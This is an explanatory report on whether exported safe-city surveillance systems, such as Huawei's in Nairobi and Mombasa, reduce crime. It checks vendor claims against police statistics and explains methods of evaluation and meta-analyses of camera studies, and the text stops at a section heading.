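# Do exported AI surveillance systems reduce crime? The evidence and how to audit the claims

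## What is sold, and what it takes to show that it cuts crime

A safe city system is a package of policing equipment that links street cameras, a command centre, the police radio network and software that analyses the video. Governments in every region run such systems, and many buy them from abroad. Huawei, Hikvision and other Chinese companies lead the trade, while companies from the United States, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Israel and the Gulf sell whole systems or parts of them. Sellers and buyers often say that the systems reduce crime, and some claim a specific percentage reduction.

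A percentage like that is easy to produce but hard to check, partly because "the system" includes a lot of ordinary equipment with no AI in it.

### What the package contains

Kenya bought one of the first safe city systems in Africa. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung (FES), a German political foundation, describes it in *China's International Development Cooperation*. Huawei built the system with Safaricom, a Kenyan mobile operator, and by 2016 it connected 1,800 cameras in Nairobi and Mombasa with 195 police stations and 7,600 officers. Most of the cameras cover downtown Nairobi, and about 200 are at checkpoints. The police also got a private wireless broadband network, handheld devices, and a command centre where dispatchers can follow events on a digital map. Staff can use a video platform to watch footage live, store it, review it later, share it, and collect it as evidence.

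None of that has to involve AI. The AI in a safe city system is software that runs on the video or on police records. Face matching compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, a set of face images of people the police are looking for. Number-plate reading turns a picture of a plate into text and checks it against a list, such as one of stolen cars. Behaviour alerts draw an operator's attention to a crowd, an abandoned bag or an object that looks like a weapon. Crime prediction, or predictive policing, uses past crime data to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them.

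Buyers get very different systems. Under its "Safe City" label, Huawei offers face and plate recognition, crowd monitoring, noise detection, abandoned-object detection and social media monitoring, according to *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. *Police video surveillance and crime* (Rodriguez-Martinez and Dominguez, 2025) reports that Ecuador had 4,730 police cameras running in August 2019, only a small number of them with facial recognition. In Albania, the government's press agency, MIA, announced the first phase of a Smart City project in 20 Tirana schools, with AI meant to spot dangerous objects, follow vehicles linked to crime and locate wanted people (*Nis projekti Smart City, Inteligjenca Artificiale dhe sistemi i monitorimit rrisin sigurinë*).

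Police can also add the software years after the cameras. Hong Kong, which is not an export customer in the sense used here, did this in November 2026, when it extended AI functions across its camera network to monitor crowds, read number plates and track suspects (CNA, *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network*, 2026). So a country with "AI surveillance" may use face matching in only a small part of a large, otherwise ordinary camera network, and nobody can isolate the AI's effect from an overall crime figure.

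### Who sells, who buys and who lends

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) give the broadest count of the trade in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*. They searched company announcements and news reports for cross-border sales of surveillance AI and had people check each result. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones. China made 250 of these deals, or about 15%, and the United States made 215. China also made the most smart-city deals, with 158, followed by Germany with 124.

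Counting deals is an imperfect measure because a contract for a single bridge counts the same as one for a national network, and the data include sales to private customers. American companies may also not disclose sales to autocracies, although Beraja and colleagues found similar patterns when they excluded the United States. China's lead looks larger by other measures. Biometric Update's *How China outsells everyone on facial recognition surveillance* reports that China had 83 trading partners in facial recognition over the same years, against 48 for the United States. Two Chinese firms, Hikvision and Dahua, make nearly 40% of the world's surveillance cameras, according to Feldstein (2022) in *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance*.

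Feldstein, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also keeps an index of governments with AI surveillance of any kind. The *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* lists 97 countries, 52 of them democracies. Its entries record whether state authorities have such a capability in public spaces, so they are a poor guide to how much of it there is. *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, published by IPVM, which covers the video surveillance industry, criticised the original 2019 version for its comparisons between countries and for misjudging which companies matter where. Feldstein revised some of it in response.

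Spending gives a better sense of scale, at least for Africa. In March 2026 the Institute of Development Studies (IDS), a British research institute, published a study of 11 African countries by the African Digital Rights Network. According to IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa to Spy on Citizens* (2026), the study found that these countries had spent at least US$2 billion on face recognition and car tracking. Nigeria spent the most, at more than US$470 million, followed by Mauritius at US$456 million and Kenya at US$219 million. The true total must be higher, because the researchers had no figures for two of the countries and incomplete accounts for the other nine. Korean, Israeli and American companies sell in these markets, but Chinese companies supply and finance the vast majority of the equipment.

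A typical purchase includes 2,000 to 5,000 cameras, according to ADF Magazine, a US Africa Command publication that reported on the same study. Nigeria has 10,000, Egypt 6,000, and Algeria and Uganda about 5,000 each, according to the news site iAfrica. Nigeria's system cost about US$47,000 per camera, so most of the money presumably went to networks, control rooms, software and servicing.

Counts of countries with Chinese safe city systems depend heavily on what is included. Shinn (2026), in *Chinese Companies Expand Surveillance Projects in Africa*, repeats a figure of at least 26 African countries, which includes those where systems are only planned or have stalled. CSIS's *China's Smart Cities in Africa* lists nine current users and omits Nigeria, Egypt and Algeria. CSIS counted 73 Huawei "Safe City" agreements in 52 countries up to September 2019, but these include memoranda of understanding,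 which do not oblige anyone to build a system.

Few large buyers rely on one supplier. According to Feldstein, Saudi Arabia hired Huawei to build safe cities, got face recognition cameras from Japan's NEC and mass surveillance systems from Britain's BAE, and used Google and Microsoft for its cloud servers. In Kenya, Jili (2022), in *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa (part 4 of 6)*, found Huawei cameras and Hikvision face recognition in central Nairobi, software from the Hong Kong company SenseTime at the borders, and an NEC face recognition system at Mombasa's airport, installed with support from a Japanese-funded project. Crediting one vendor with a fall in Kenyan crime would therefore require separating its effect from those of the other systems.

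Finance usually comes from the seller's country. A Chinese package might include a US$250 million soft loan from the Export-Import Bank of China, on condition that the buyer takes cameras from Hikvision and a command centre from Huawei or ZTE (Semafor, *Africa’s rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech*, 2026). State subsidies help Chinese firms quote prices often 30 to 40% below Western ones, according to the CSIS paper on smart cities. Guinea's recent Exim Bank loan pays for surveillance at 324 sites in eight cities, and the government lists public security, emergency response and urban planning among its purposes.

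Gulf lenders have begun to make similar loans. In March 2025, Albania's government asked parliament to ratify a US$118 million loan from an Abu Dhabi fund. The opposition Democratic Party alleges that the loan will pay for an overpriced contract that Presight AI, an Abu Dhabi company, obtained without a tender (Albeu.com, *Smart City/ Denoncimi i PD*, 2026). When a loan does fix the supplier in advance, no rival bidder has a reason to question the promised effect on crime.

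### How a system could lower crime, and how it could raise the count

Economists usually start from Gary Becker's 1968 model of the offender's choice. In the form that Rodriguez-Martinez and Dominguez use, a person commits a crime if

(1 − p) · U(not caught) + p · U(caught) > U(not offending)

where p is the chance of capture and U is the value, or utility, that the person puts on each outcome. Solving for p gives the chance of capture at which the crime stops paying:

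p* = [U(not caught) − U(not offending)] / [U(not caught) − U(caught)]

In an invented example, a bag-snatcher values a clean getaway at 100, an arrest at −400 and an honest evening at 0. Stealing is then worthwhile only while the chance of arrest is below a threshold of 100/500, or 20%. If cameras raise that chance from 5% to 10%, the thief keeps stealing, but if they raise it from 15% to 25%, the thief stops. Cameras therefore deter people who were already near their threshold, which is one reason to expect a clear effect in some places and none in others.

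Deterrence depends on the thief's own estimate of p, so a visible camera can deter even if nobody is monitoring it, as long as thieves believe somebody is. That estimate applies only to the area the camera covers, so "not offending" there may mean snatching a bag three streets away. Criminologists call it displacement when crime moves to places, times or targets that the system does not cover.

Arrests also reduce crime more directly, because a person in custody cannot rob anyone in the street. This effect, called incapacitation, takes time to build up. Live video helps if staff practise active monitoring, meaning they watch the feeds and send police. They can follow a suspect from camera to camera and direct a patrol to the right corner, and the patrol occasionally arrives before a fight turns into a stabbing. *Surveillance cameras and crime* (Alexandrie, 2017), a review of the strongest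 studies up to then, cites research suggesting that cameras work better with active monitoring, though not every study finds this. Recordings can also help afterwards to identify a suspect or persuade a court.

All of this depends on staff. Ecuador's emergency service, which runs the cameras, has a little over 1,500 employees and assigns 65% of them to surveillance. If those roughly 1,000 people work three equal shifts, each person on duty has about 14 cameras to watch. That is a large payroll by the standards of most buyers, which explains the appeal of software sold as a way to show operators where to look. But each AI function would raise p only for particular people. Face matching can find only people whose pictures are already on the watchlist, so it doesn't help catch a first offender whom the police have never photographed. Plate readers can help only with crimes that involve a vehicle.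 Crime prediction has an effect only if it sends patrols to better places than they would have gone to anyway.

The same system can push the figures up. Rodriguez-Martinez and Dominguez point out that people who feel safer under a camera may take more risks, such as walking home late or leaving the car unlocked, which gives thieves more chances. Victims may also report more often, because a camera makes it likelier that the police will find the culprit. More reporting raises recorded crime, the crimes that people report and the police enter in their files, even if the number of crimes committed stays the same. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a district has 200 thefts a year and victims report half of them, so the police record 100. If cameras cut thefts to 180 but victims now report 60%, the police record 108. Recorded thefts rise by 8% although actual thefts fell by 10%.

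### Why a fall after installation proves little

Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks* quotes the IDS study's finding of "no compelling evidence" that the African systems reduce crime or terrorism. Some of the systems may still work, even though nobody has shown it. Sellers and ministries mostly offer one type of evidence, a crime count before installation and a lower one after.

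A before-and-after comparison lacks a counterfactual, the crime that would have occurred in the same place and period without the system. Nobody can observe this, so researchers have to estimate it, most simply from similar places that got no cameras. In an invented example, recorded crimes in the camera area fall from 100 in the year before installation to 54 in the year after. That is a 46% cut, the same figure that Huawei gives for Kenya. Over the same two years, recorded crimes in similar areas without cameras fall from 100 to 70, perhaps because unemployment dropped or the whole country was getting safer. We would therefore expect about 70 crimes in the camera area without the cameras. It had 54, which is 16 fewer, or about 23%. The estimated reduction is half the headline figure, but still worthwhile.

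A national trend is only one possible cause of the other half. Governments often buy after a shock, and police put cameras where crime has lately been worst. Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented the school surveillance system as a response to the killing of a pupil at the "Fan Noli" school. Such killings are so rare that the chosen schools will most likely have none next year, with or without AI. The effect is weaker for street crime, but an area chosen because of an unusually bad year still tends to have a more ordinary one next, which statisticians call regression to the mean. The timing of installation can also hide a benefit. Alexandrie quotes the economists Stutzer and Zehnder on this: if whatever drove crime up is still at work after installation, cameras will seem to go with higher crime even if they hold it down.

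A new command centre often changes how incidents are logged, so recorded crime can change even when actual crime does not. For example, an offence once filed as a robbery may now be filed as a theft or a lost phone. Researchers can guard against this by using a second measure that does not rely on the same records. For Ecuador, Rodriguez-Martinez and Dominguez used 2.2 million emergency calls alongside 447,000 police reports of property crime. In Britain, Gill and Spriggs surveyed residents about their experience of crime in their 2005 study of 13 camera schemes.

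Other police measures are the hardest influence on crime to separate out, because so many of them are sold in the same package. Nairobi's police got radios, a dispatch map and a command centre along with the cameras. If a city also hires officers or sends many more patrols into the centre that year, even a perfect comparison with other cities would measure the combined effect. That may be enough for a buyer who wants to know whether the total spending was worthwhile, but it cannot show that facial recognition reduced crime.

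### Ways of estimating the missing number

The invented example uses a difference-in-differences calculation, which subtracts the change in comparison areas (a fall of 30) from the change in the areas that got the system (a fall of 46) and attributes the remaining fall of 16 to the system. This removes the effect of anything that changes crime equally in both groups. It assumes that crime in the two groups would have moved in parallel without the cameras, which researchers can probe by checking whether it did so in earlier years. If only the camera areas had an unusually bad year before installation, the assumption fails and regression to the mean biases the estimate again.

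Displacement can make the method badly overstate the effect of cameras. Suppose eight of the 70 crimes in the comparison areas were committed by thieves who had moved away from the cameras. Without cameras, each group of areas would have recorded 62 crimes, or 124 in total. With them, the counts are 54 and 70, which is also 124. The cameras prevented no crime overall, but the method reports 16 fewer crimes because it counts each of the eight displaced crimes twice, as a reduction in the camera areas and as an increase in the comparison areas. If thieves instead avoid the whole neighbourhood, crime falls in the comparison areas too, and the method understates the effect. Careful studies therefore look separately at the streets just outside the cameras' view and choose comparison areas further away.

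Crime counts vary from year to year by chance, which makes estimates based on small counts imprecise. If the four counts in the example vary as independent random events do, the 95% range around the 23% estimate runs from a cut of about half to a rise of about a fifth, so we could not rule out that the cameras did nothing. With ten times as many crimes in each count, the range would narrow to a cut of between 11% and 33%. If a vendor reports a percentage for one district without the underlying counts, readers cannot tell how precise it is.

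An interrupted time series needs no comparison area. The researcher uses a long series of crime counts, such as monthly totals over several years, to estimate the trend and seasonal pattern before installation, then projects them forward. The estimated effect is the difference between the projected and actual counts. This method accounts for a steady decline that was already under way, and the long series shows whether the last months before installation were unusually bad. It cannot separate the system's effect from that of anything else that changed in the same month, such as a new police chief or a curfew.

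A natural experiment uses an accident of administration or geography that gave cameras to some places and not others for reasons unrelated to crime. In Ecuador, for example, technicians used past data to pick out crime-prone areas, but the exact block within each area depended on such things as a usable lamp post, a good internet connection and a nearby school or hospital. Rodriguez-Martinez and Dominguez treat the choice of block as unrelated to crime and compare blocks at different distances from a camera, before and after, as installation spread across the country. How far to trust that assumption is a matter of judgement, because blocks with a hospital or good internet are busier than others and may have had different crime trends anyway, the committee had some discretion, and the agency kept no systematic record of the maps it worked from. The design is still much stronger than a before-and-after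 count.

In a randomised trial, researchers draw lots to decide which places get cameras. Given enough places, the two groups are alike on average in everything else that affects crime, including things nobody measured, so choosing places after a bad year no longer biases the result. Displacement and changes in recording still can. Such trials are rare. Alexandrie searched in 2017 for randomised and natural experiments on surveillance cameras anywhere in the world and found seven, only two of them randomised. Exported systems are even harder to test this way, because a city that buys one command centre and switches on the whole network at once has no areas without cameras left for comparison. A city could still draw lots for the order in which neighbourhoods get cameras, but someone has to arrange that before installation starts.

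## Claims made by vendors and governments

Few of the before-and-after crime counts that vendors and governments publish include enough detail to check. Huawei's figure for Kenya is the best to examine, because the company named a source and the Kenyan police publish their counts every year.

### Huawei's 46% in Kenya

Kenya's interior ministry signed the contract with Safaricom on 25 November 2014 for KSh14.9 billion before tax, about US$165 million at the time. According to Safaricom (2014), the company would build the system at its own cost within 18 months. The government would use it free for a year and then pay in annual instalments from 2016. Construction went faster than planned, and the police took over the first phase in late May 2015, according to Capital FM's *Safaricom hands over phase 1 of CCTV project* (2015).

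The 46% figure had appeared in the Kenyan press by July 2016, when the technology site Techarena (2016) included it in a story on Huawei's plans for the country. That October, in a press release for its Safe City summit in Nairobi, Huawei (2016) said that crime rates fell by 46% from 2014 to 2015 "in areas covered by the Safe City project", citing the Kenya Police annual report. Huawei repeated the figure in its slides *Nigeria Smart City Deployment Drives Digital Economy & Growth* (2019).

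People who repeat the claim tend to leave out that it applies only to covered areas. For example, *Huawei's surveillance tech in Kenya* (Francois, 2020) gives the claim as a 46% drop in Nairobi.

### What the police counted

Huawei's source appears to be the National Police Service's *Crime Situation Report 2015* (2015). The counts below come from that report, the police service's *Annual Crime Report 2016* (2016) and *Crime Situation Report 2017* (2017), and The Standard's *The 2014 national crime statistics*, a newspaper summary of the 2014 police report.

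| Year | Nairobi | Mombasa | All Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 8,929 | – | 71,832 |
| 2014 | 7,288 or 6,732 | 2,946 | 69,376 |
| 2015 | 4,383 | 3,194 | 72,490 |
| 2016 | 4,954 | 3,034 | 76,986 |
| 2017 | 7,434 | 2,847 | 77,992 |

The police have published two crime totals for Nairobi in 2014 and have not explained the difference. The 2016 report gives a third, 6,064, but this is a clerical error. Its 2014 column is scrambled, and 6,064 is the total for Eastern region. The 2017 report also raises Nairobi's 2015 total to 4,677. The increase of 294 is exactly the number of crimes that the airport and railway police recorded that year, and the same table lists those crimes again in separate rows.

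With the errors set aside, recorded crime between 2014 and 2015 fell by 35% or 40% in Nairobi, depending on the starting total, and rose by 8% in Mombasa. Across the two cities together, it fell by 22% to 26%. No region of Kenya recorded a 46% fall.

In 2019, CSIS checked Huawei's claim against the police figures and correctly reported a smaller fall in crime in Nairobi, a slight rise in Mombasa, and more crime in Nairobi in 2017 than before installation. Other writers then exaggerated the gap between Huawei's figure and the police figures for Nairobi. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Huawei's Claims That It Makes Cities Safer Mostly Look Like Hype* called Nairobi's decrease "far less" than Huawei's figure, and the news site Domino Theory called it "much smaller". The police recorded a fall of 35% to 40%, which is smaller than Huawei's 46% but still very large.

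Huawei could also be right about the covered areas, since most of the cameras are in downtown Nairobi, where crime may have fallen further than in the rest of the city. Outsiders cannot check this because the police reports do not break crime down below the county level, give monthly totals only for the whole country, and do not list camera sites. Critics' claims cannot be checked with these reports either. Bulelani Jili, for example, writes in *A Technological Fix* that crime has risen in the Nairobi neighbourhoods with the system, but the police publish no neighbourhood counts.

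Suppose crime did fall by 46% in the areas with cameras, and that those areas had half of Nairobi's recorded crime in 2014. If the city's total fell by 40%, crime in the areas without cameras must have fallen by about 34%. For every 100 crimes in 2014, the areas with cameras would have had 54 in 2015 and the others 66, so the cameras could account for a reduction of about 18%. With the lower 2014 total, the same calculation gives about 29%. Either reduction would be a good result for a city, but both are well below 46%.

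### Did the cameras cause the fall?

Recorded crime fell in Nairobi in 2015 but rose by almost 10% in the rest of Kenya, so the fall was not part of a national trend. This gives some support to the police's claim that the cameras were responsible, reported in Nation's *Kilifi leads in murders while Nairobi has most crimes, police report says*.

The timing makes it hard to attribute the whole 46% fall in crime to the system. CSIS says the equipment was installed in 2014, but Safaricom signed the contract only five weeks before the end of that year, and the police had the system for a little over seven months of 2015. If crime in the covered areas had stayed at its 2014 level until the handover, it would have had to drop by nearly 80% afterwards to produce a 46% fall for the whole year. Some cameras were probably up before May and may have deterred a few thieves, but it is much more likely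 that crime was already falling. It had fallen the year before, when the system did not exist, by 18% on one of the police's totals and 24% on the other.

Kenyan regional crime counts also vary widely from year to year even without cameras. In Eastern region, which was not part of the project, recorded crime fell by 32% in 2014 and then rose by 72% in 2015. Eastern accounts for most of the rise outside Nairobi, which makes the rest of Kenya a poor comparison group. Mombasa is more useful as a second test of the system, since it got the same system from the same companies at the same time and its count went up.

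The police were also taking other measures against crime. Their 2015 report lists seven, including more foot and vehicle patrols, community policing and tighter security at government buildings. The list does not include cameras, which the report mentions only in its recommendations, where the police ask for modernised "ICT/CCTV infrastructure".

The newspaper Nation credited surveillance of buildings in Nairobi with a 36% drop in theft from buildings. In the police report, 36% is the drop for the whole of Kenya, from 352 cases to 224, and it came after an 81% rise the year before, from 195. The drop looks like regression to the mean rather than an effect of the cameras.

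After falling, Nairobi's crime count rose by 13% in 2016 and by 50% in 2017, to 7,434, which is above either of the 2014 totals. This rise is weak evidence that the system failed, though critics often cite it as proof. Kenya held two presidential votes in 2017, and the police attributed part of that year's changes to the election. Some of the biggest increases were also in crimes that street cameras hardly affect. Between 2015 and 2017, thefts by employees in Nairobi rose from 245 to 520, and economic crimes, which are mostly fraud, rose from 539 to 935. Either these crimes became much more common in two years, or something changed in how victims reported them and how the police recorded them. If changes in recording can raise the count that fast, they may also have lowered it in 2015.

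*Nairobi led in crime as cases surged in 2024* (Kipkemoi, 2025), citing the national statistics bureau, reports 5,844 crimes in Nairobi in 2020, a peak of 11,108 in 2023 and 9,717 in 2024. *Revealed* (Gumbihi, 2026) reports 9,958 for 2025. Recorded crime in the city was more than twice as high in 2025 as in 2015, but the city also grew over that period, so neither this rise nor the earlier fall shows whether surveillance reduced crime.

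### Huawei's replies

Huawei told Bloomberg Businessweek by email that comparing crime figures before and after installation can mislead, because its products "exponentially increase the ability to analyze crime rates". The company seems to mean that police with better data systems record more crime. That is a fair point and may well explain some of the later increases in recorded crime. But if the objection is valid, Huawei should not use its 46% figure, which is also a before-and-after comparison.

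The company also said that its marketing relies on information from customers. This is plausible, and it would explain how the company had a figure for "covered areas" that the police never published. If so, the Kenyan police would hold the evidence for the claim, but they did not answer Bloomberg Businessweek's questions.

Adam Lane, a public affairs director at Huawei, told Francois that lighting, drug use, unemployment and inequality all affect crime, and that Huawei's system cannot address these causes but does help with prevention and response. Few criminologists would disagree. This claim is much more modest than the one in the press release, which gives no cause for the improvement other than the system.

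Another defence is that the system helps to catch and convict people. Thomas Lynch, an analyst at the research firm IHS Markit, told Francois that evidence capture and the number of "citizens brought to justice" kept increasing. Lynch did not work for Huawei but had been a keynote speaker at its 2016 summit. At that summit, Dean Yu, the chief executive of Huawei Kenya, said that recordings and number-plate tracking give the police better evidence and raise conviction rates, according to the journalist Kathy Gibson. Neither gave a number, and the police reports for 2015 to 2017 do not include conviction rates. This claim should be easier to support than the one about crime, but somebody would have to count the cases in which a recording helped.

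Yu was more candid about deterrence. In *ICT collaboration adds layer of safety to Nairobi, Mombasa* (Mamabolo, 2016), Yu uses the words "Our feeling is" to introduce the claims that criminals now fear the cameras and that car theft and pickpocketing are down.

According to Gibson, Chen Qui, who headed Huawei's government business, told the same summit that Nairobi's crime rate had fallen by as much as 60% in the last year, particularly car theft and street robbery. If Chen meant 2016, the claim conflicts with police counts, which show robberies in Nairobi rising from 256 to 295 and vehicle thefts from 189 to 195. If Chen meant 2015, the figure is well above the 46% in Huawei's press release from the same event.

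### Response times and the unnamed city

*Safaricom*, a later Huawei case study, omits the crime figure. Its main claim is that the new command centre cut the average police response time from 30 minutes to 8. Such a system is more naturally suited to improving response times, since dispatchers who can see where the patrols are should be able to send the nearest one. Before the project, they had a narrowband radio network and no video.

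The baseline is the weak part of the claim. A computerised dispatch system logs the time of every call and arrival, so the average of 8 minutes could come from its records. The old average of 30 minutes must have come from somewhere else, and Huawei gives no source for it. Francois writes that the police could take hours to respond before the system arrived. Both accounts may be true of different calls, but then the average depends heavily on which calls somebody chose to include.

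Claims about individual incidents are easier to believe. When al-Shabaab, a Somali militant group, attacked a Nairobi hotel in January 2019, staff at the police command centre traced the attackers' vehicle and helped direct the response. One officer told Francois that the system had made the difference between life and death for many people. It probably did help, but an account like this cannot provide a rate of crime reduction, because nobody knows how the same attack would have gone with the old radios.

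The most ambitious claims come from a Huawei presentation that CSIS found. Huawei said that in a city identified only as "XX Safe City", violent crime fell by 15%, the case clearance rate rose by 45%, response time dropped from 10 minutes to 4.5, and citizen satisfaction rose from 60.2% to 98.3%. It did not give the period or the source of the data.

The claimed 15% drop in violent crime is the least surprising of these figures, though it would be an excellent result for a large city. The clearance figure is ambiguous. If the police used to solve 20% of cases, a 45% increase could mean that they now solve 29% or 65%. Clearance rates also rise if officers record fewer of the cases they have no hope of solving, which would also lower the crime count.

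The satisfaction figure is hard to believe for any police service. The share of residents who were dissatisfied or had no favourable opinion fell from 39.8% before the system to 1.7% afterwards, which would mean that about 24 in every 25 of them changed their minds. A survey could produce that drop if it asked different people the second time, or if people were afraid to complain.

### Other sellers and other governments

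Huawei is easy to criticize because it publishes so many figures, but it does not sell these systems alone. In 2016 it listed Sweden's Hexagon, Denmark's Milestone, Germany's SAP and the consultancy Accenture among its safe city partners. The list does not show which of them, if any, worked on the Kenyan system, but a crime figure for a whole package helps each company sell its part.

A brochure for the British market from Motorola Solutions, the American radio and video company, describes software that can find a person in hours of footage by the colour of their clothes and alert staff to unusual movement. Its footnotes cite a research summary on cameras from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales. Outside research is better evidence than a customer testimonial, but studies of ordinary cameras give a buyer no estimate of what the software adds.

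Governments also make these claims, often with fewer details than the sellers. Officials have quoted crime reductions for live facial recognition in Croydon and São Paulo, and for number-plate readers in San Francisco. In March 2019, the police official in charge of the command centre in Islamabad, Pakistan, told a visiting Chinese delegation that thefts, robberies and terrorism had declined sharply soon after it opened in mid-2016. Huawei's system there has 1,950 cameras and cost about US$100 million.

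Bloomberg Businessweek compared the official's claim with the official statistics. Robberies, burglaries and thefts in Islamabad fell by 6.7% in 2016 and by smaller amounts after that, but by 2018 they were 24% above their 2015 level. The official was right that crime fell soon after the opening, but the decline was modest and had more than reversed by the time of the speech. A parliamentary committee found that half the cameras were out of order, which could explain much of the increase. Burglaries and robberies fell again in the first eight months of 2019. Lahore also bought a Huawei system, but the police published figures only for the whole province.

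The table shows how much each claim leaves out. The last column covers only the number itself, not whether the system caused the change.

| Claim | Place | Period and baseline | Comparison group | Data source | Could an outsider reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei: crime down 46% | "Covered" parts of Nairobi and Mombasa, boundaries not given | 2015 against 2014 | None | Kenya Police annual report | No. County totals: Nairobi down 35–40%, Mombasa up 8% |
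| Huawei's Chen, in Gibson: crime down as much as 60% | Nairobi | "The last year", baseline unclear | None | "Initial figures" | No. Police counts do not match |
| Kenyan police, in Nation: cameras cut crime | Nairobi | 2015 against 2014 | None | Police counts | Yes, apart from the two totals for 2014 |
| Huawei: response time cut from 30 minutes to 8 | Kenya, area not given | Not given | None | Not given | No |
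| Huawei slide, in CSIS: violent crime down 15%, clearance up 45%, satisfaction at 98.3% | Unnamed | Not given | None | Not given | No |
| Islamabad police, in Bloomberg Businessweek: "sharp decline" in theft and robbery | Islamabad | After mid-2016, baseline not given | None | Not given | Partly. Official counts fell 6.7% in 2016 and were 24% above 2015 by 2018 |

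## What controlled studies of police cameras have found

No vendor or government in the table above offered a comparison group. Criminologists have been evaluating cameras with comparison groups since the late 1970s. *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) pooled four decades of their results and found that, on average, crime fell by about 13% in areas with cameras relative to similar areas without them. That reduction is useful but far below Huawei's 46%, and it depends heavily on where the cameras are and what the police do with them.

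### Choosing and combining the studies

A study qualified if cameras were the main measure under test and the researchers counted crimes before and after installation, both in the camera area and in a reasonably similar area without cameras. Each area also needed at least 20 crimes before installation, because smaller counts vary too much by chance. For an earlier edition of the review, *Effects of Closed Circuit Television Surveillance on Crime* (2008), Welsh and Farrington rejected 48 of the 92 evaluations they obtained, mostly for lacking a comparison area. Many of the rejected studies reported that crime fell after the cameras went up.

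The earlier edition had 44 qualifying studies. Piza, Welsh and colleagues (2018), in *CCTV and Crime Prevention*, a report for the Swedish crime prevention council that commissioned the review, had 80. The reviewers could combine 76 of these. For each one they calculated a relative effect size:

relative effect size = (crimes before in camera area × crimes after in comparison area) ÷ (crimes after in camera area × crimes before in comparison area)

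An effect size of 1 means that crime changed by the same proportion in both areas, and a value above 1 means that the area with cameras did better. The percentage reduction is 1 − 1/(effect size). In the invented district, crimes fell from 100 to 54 while similar areas went from 100 to 70, so the effect size is (100 × 70) ÷ (54 × 100), or 1.30. This gives the same 23% reduction as before.

Crime can fall after cameras are installed but fall further in places without them, so a vendor's before-and-after figure can mislead. In Cambridge, England, police-recorded crime in the city centre fell by 14% in the 11 months after 30 cameras were installed, but it fell by 27% in a shopping area without cameras. The effect size was therefore about 0.85 (0.73 divided by 0.86), meaning the centre had about 18% more recorded crime than the comparison would predict. In surveys, the share of people who said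 they had been victims rose by three percentage points in both areas, so the cameras may have had no effect on crime while leading people to report more of it, or the police to record more.

To pool the studies, the reviewers take the logarithm of each effect size and weight it by its precision. The variance of the logarithm is roughly the sum of one divided by each of the four crime counts, so a study with thousands of crimes gets more weight than one with dozens. Crime counts vary more than chance alone would produce, and Welsh and Farrington allowed for this by multiplying each term by 1.2 plus 0.0008 for every crime in that count. This factor is about 1.8 for 760 crimes, the average for an area in their studies. Where results differed by more than chance could explain, they also used a random-effects model, which assumes that cameras have different true effects in different places and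 estimates the average.

The pooled effect size in 2019 was 1.14, with a 95% range of 1.07 to 1.22, which corresponds to a cut in crime of 7% to 18%. *CCTV Toolkit technical report* (Gaffney, Jolliffe and White, 2023), a study for the British charity Youth Endowment Fund, converts the same result into a 10% cut because it first translates it into another statistic. Buyers may therefore see both 10% and 13% quoted for the same finding.

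The average is a poor forecast for any one city. Gaffney and colleagues report that about 86% of the variation between the studies reflects real differences rather than chance. If the studies had roughly equal weight, that figure and the 95% range imply that most schemes' underlying results lie between a halving of crime and a rise of about half. Some of this spread must come from badly matched comparison areas. Only three of the 76 studies found an increase in crime too large to put down to chance.

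### Settings and types of crime

The table gives the main 2019 results from Gaffney and colleagues' report. The percentages come from the formula above, except the overall 13%, which is the reviewers' own figure. The formula gives 12% when applied to the rounded effect size.

| Group | Studies | Effect size (95% range) | Change in crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 76 | 1.14 (1.07–1.22) | −13% |
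| Car parks | 8 | 1.59 (1.05–2.39) | −37% |
| Drug crime | 6 | 1.25 (1.01–1.55) | −20% |
| Vehicle crime | 23 | 1.16 (1.02–1.34) | −14% |
| Property crime | 22 | 1.16 (1.02–1.32) | −14% |
| Violent crime | 29 | 1.05 (0.95–1.16) | −5%, not significant |
| Disorder | 5 | 0.99 (0.85–1.16) | +1%, not significant |
| Active monitoring | 54 | 1.17 (1.08–1.27) | −15% |
| Passive monitoring | – | 1.02 (0.95–1.08) | −2%, not significant |
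| Cameras alone | 36 | 1.08 (0.99–1.18) | −8%, not significant |
| Cameras plus one other measure | 26 | 1.08 (0.98–1.18) | −7%, not significant |
| Cameras plus several measures | 14 | 1.51 (1.22–1.88) | −34% |
| United Kingdom | 34 | 1.26 (1.12–1.41) | −21% |

Cameras have reduced crime most in car parks. In Hartlepool, in northern England, car thefts fell by 59% over two years in car parks with cameras and by 16% in those without, an effect size of about 2. But the advantage shrank over time, and the evaluator suspected that some thieves had moved to the car parks without cameras.

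Results from city centres matter more to the buyer of an exported system. Most of Nairobi's cameras, for example, are in the city centre. The College of Policing's *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)* reports no significant overall effect across 33 studies of city and town centres, of which seven found less crime and three found more. In residential areas, crime fell by 12% across 16 studies, and two of the ten studies of housing complexes found significant reductions. None of the four public transport studies found a significant reduction, but four studies are too few to rule out an effect.

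For violent crime, the 95% range runs from a cut of about 14% to a rise of about 5%, so cameras may still have a small benefit. Police counts could also miss a reduction in violence. In a study of several British towns, police recorded more violence after cameras arrived, but hospital emergency departments treated fewer assault victims. The researchers argued that the police were finding out about more fights and stopping them sooner. Still, only three of the 23 studies in the 2008 review found a clear reduction in violence, and the Youth Endowment Fund advises against making cameras a priority for preventing it.

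Studies with stronger designs differ from the older ones on where cameras reduce crime. The randomised and natural experiments that Alexandrie reviewed found 24% to 28% less crime on public streets and in city-centre underground stations, where the older studies found little effect. They found no benefit in suburban stations, or in a randomised trial in car parks, where the older studies found the largest effect. The car parks in that trial lacked the live monitoring that most of the earlier schemes had, and regression to the mean may also have inflated the older car park results. The two groups of studies agree more closely on types of crime. The experiments also found mainly reductions in property crime and no overall fall in violent crime, although some found fewer robberies.

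### Monitoring, patrols and lighting

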